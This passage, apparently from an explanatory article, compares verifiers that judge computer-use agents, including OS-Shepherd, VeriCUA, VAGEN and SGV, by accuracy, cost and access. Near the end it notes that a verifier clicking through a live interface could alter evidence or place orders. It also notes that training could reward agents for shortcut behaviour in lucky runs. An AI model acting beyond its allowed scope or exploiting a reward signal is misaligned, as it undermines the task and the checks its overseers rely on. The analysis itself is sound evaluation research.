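| 35B | 92% → 85% | 75% → 86% | 84% → 69% | 37% → 60% |

Both models showed almost no bias toward either verdict on the full benchmark. The 9B model also got better at telling successes from failures, with its balanced accuracy rising from 79.4% to 86.3%. The larger model's balanced accuracy rose by only 2 points.

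Most of the improvement in judgment came from the first stage. Sun, Cheng and colleagues report that reinforcement learning made the model stricter but left its ability to separate successes from failures essentially unchanged. This resembles moving a cut-off, except that the developer doesn't have to calibrate anything when using the model. On OSWorld and AndroidWorld, which the researchers kept out of training, the models also caught more failures than general open models, again with little change in balanced accuracy.

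The paper says that OS-Shepherd-9B leads every similarly priced judge on the hard subset, but this holds only for accuracy, where it scored 60.2% against 57.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini had the higher balanced accuracy, 65.2% against 61.9%, because it accepted many more of the successes. OS-Shepherd is not clearly a better judge, but it is a better choice if accepting failures is the main worry, and developers can run it on their own hardware.

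### Cost and access

These methods differ greatly in what they require. For comparison, SGV adds only one short request.

| Verifier | What it needs | Reported cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier | All screenshots and actions | About 65 requests for a run with 47 screenshots |
| VAGEN | The recording and the live machine | About 17 steps and 12 images on OSWorld |
| VeriCUA (Google and Hong Kong), live | The machine after the run | About 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds on AndroidWorld |
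| VeriCUA (Google and Hong Kong), recorded | The recording | 345,000 to 378,000 tokens on OSReward |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | Last five screenshots and the agent's text | One request, about 0.13 cents |

On OSReward's recordings, VeriCUA used about ten times as many tokens as its three rival verifiers combined, though the ratio was lower on WebArena. On live phones it used far fewer tokens, because a direct query can replace a long search through screenshots. OS-Shepherd takes the least compute to run, but building it required collecting training data and training on 32 high-end graphics processors.

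Verifiers often can't get live access to the system they are checking. VeriCUA had full administrator access to its test phone, but a verifier wouldn't have that kind of access to a commercial shop's servers. When a verifier is given only an old recording, the machine is no longer available to inspect. A verifier that clicks through the interface could also change the evidence or place another order. Cui and colleagues recommend running VAGEN in a sandbox with limited permissions.

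### A standard and evidence solve different problems

SGV can't distinguish the failed kettle run from a lucky one in which the first kettle happened to be the cheapest, because the agent doesn't sort by price in either. A verifier that could open the shop and sort the results would find the 22-dollar kettle, reject the failed run and accept the lucky one. Its verdicts would be more accurate, but training on them would reward the agent in lucky runs for clicking the first result without comparing prices. A separate score for how the agent worked, like the Universal Verifier's, may therefore be useful for training.

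A verifier that gathers its own evidence can still fail if it lacks a good standard for judging that evidence. With access to the shop, it might confirm that the basket contains one blue kettle but not compare prices. The methods may work best together, since SGV's prior could prompt the verifier to compare prices and access to the shop could let it do so.

No published experiment compares these newer verifiers with SGV, since none of the papers on them includes it as a baseline. Comparing scores across papers would be misleading. GPT-5 with SGV accepted 8% of failed OSWorld runs and VeriCUA accepted 13.9%, but GPT-5 judged a weaker agent, whose failures were probably easier to spot, and VeriCUA used a different model. A fair test would have one model judge the same OSWorld runs in four conditions: with SGV's prior, with access to the machine, with both, and with neither.
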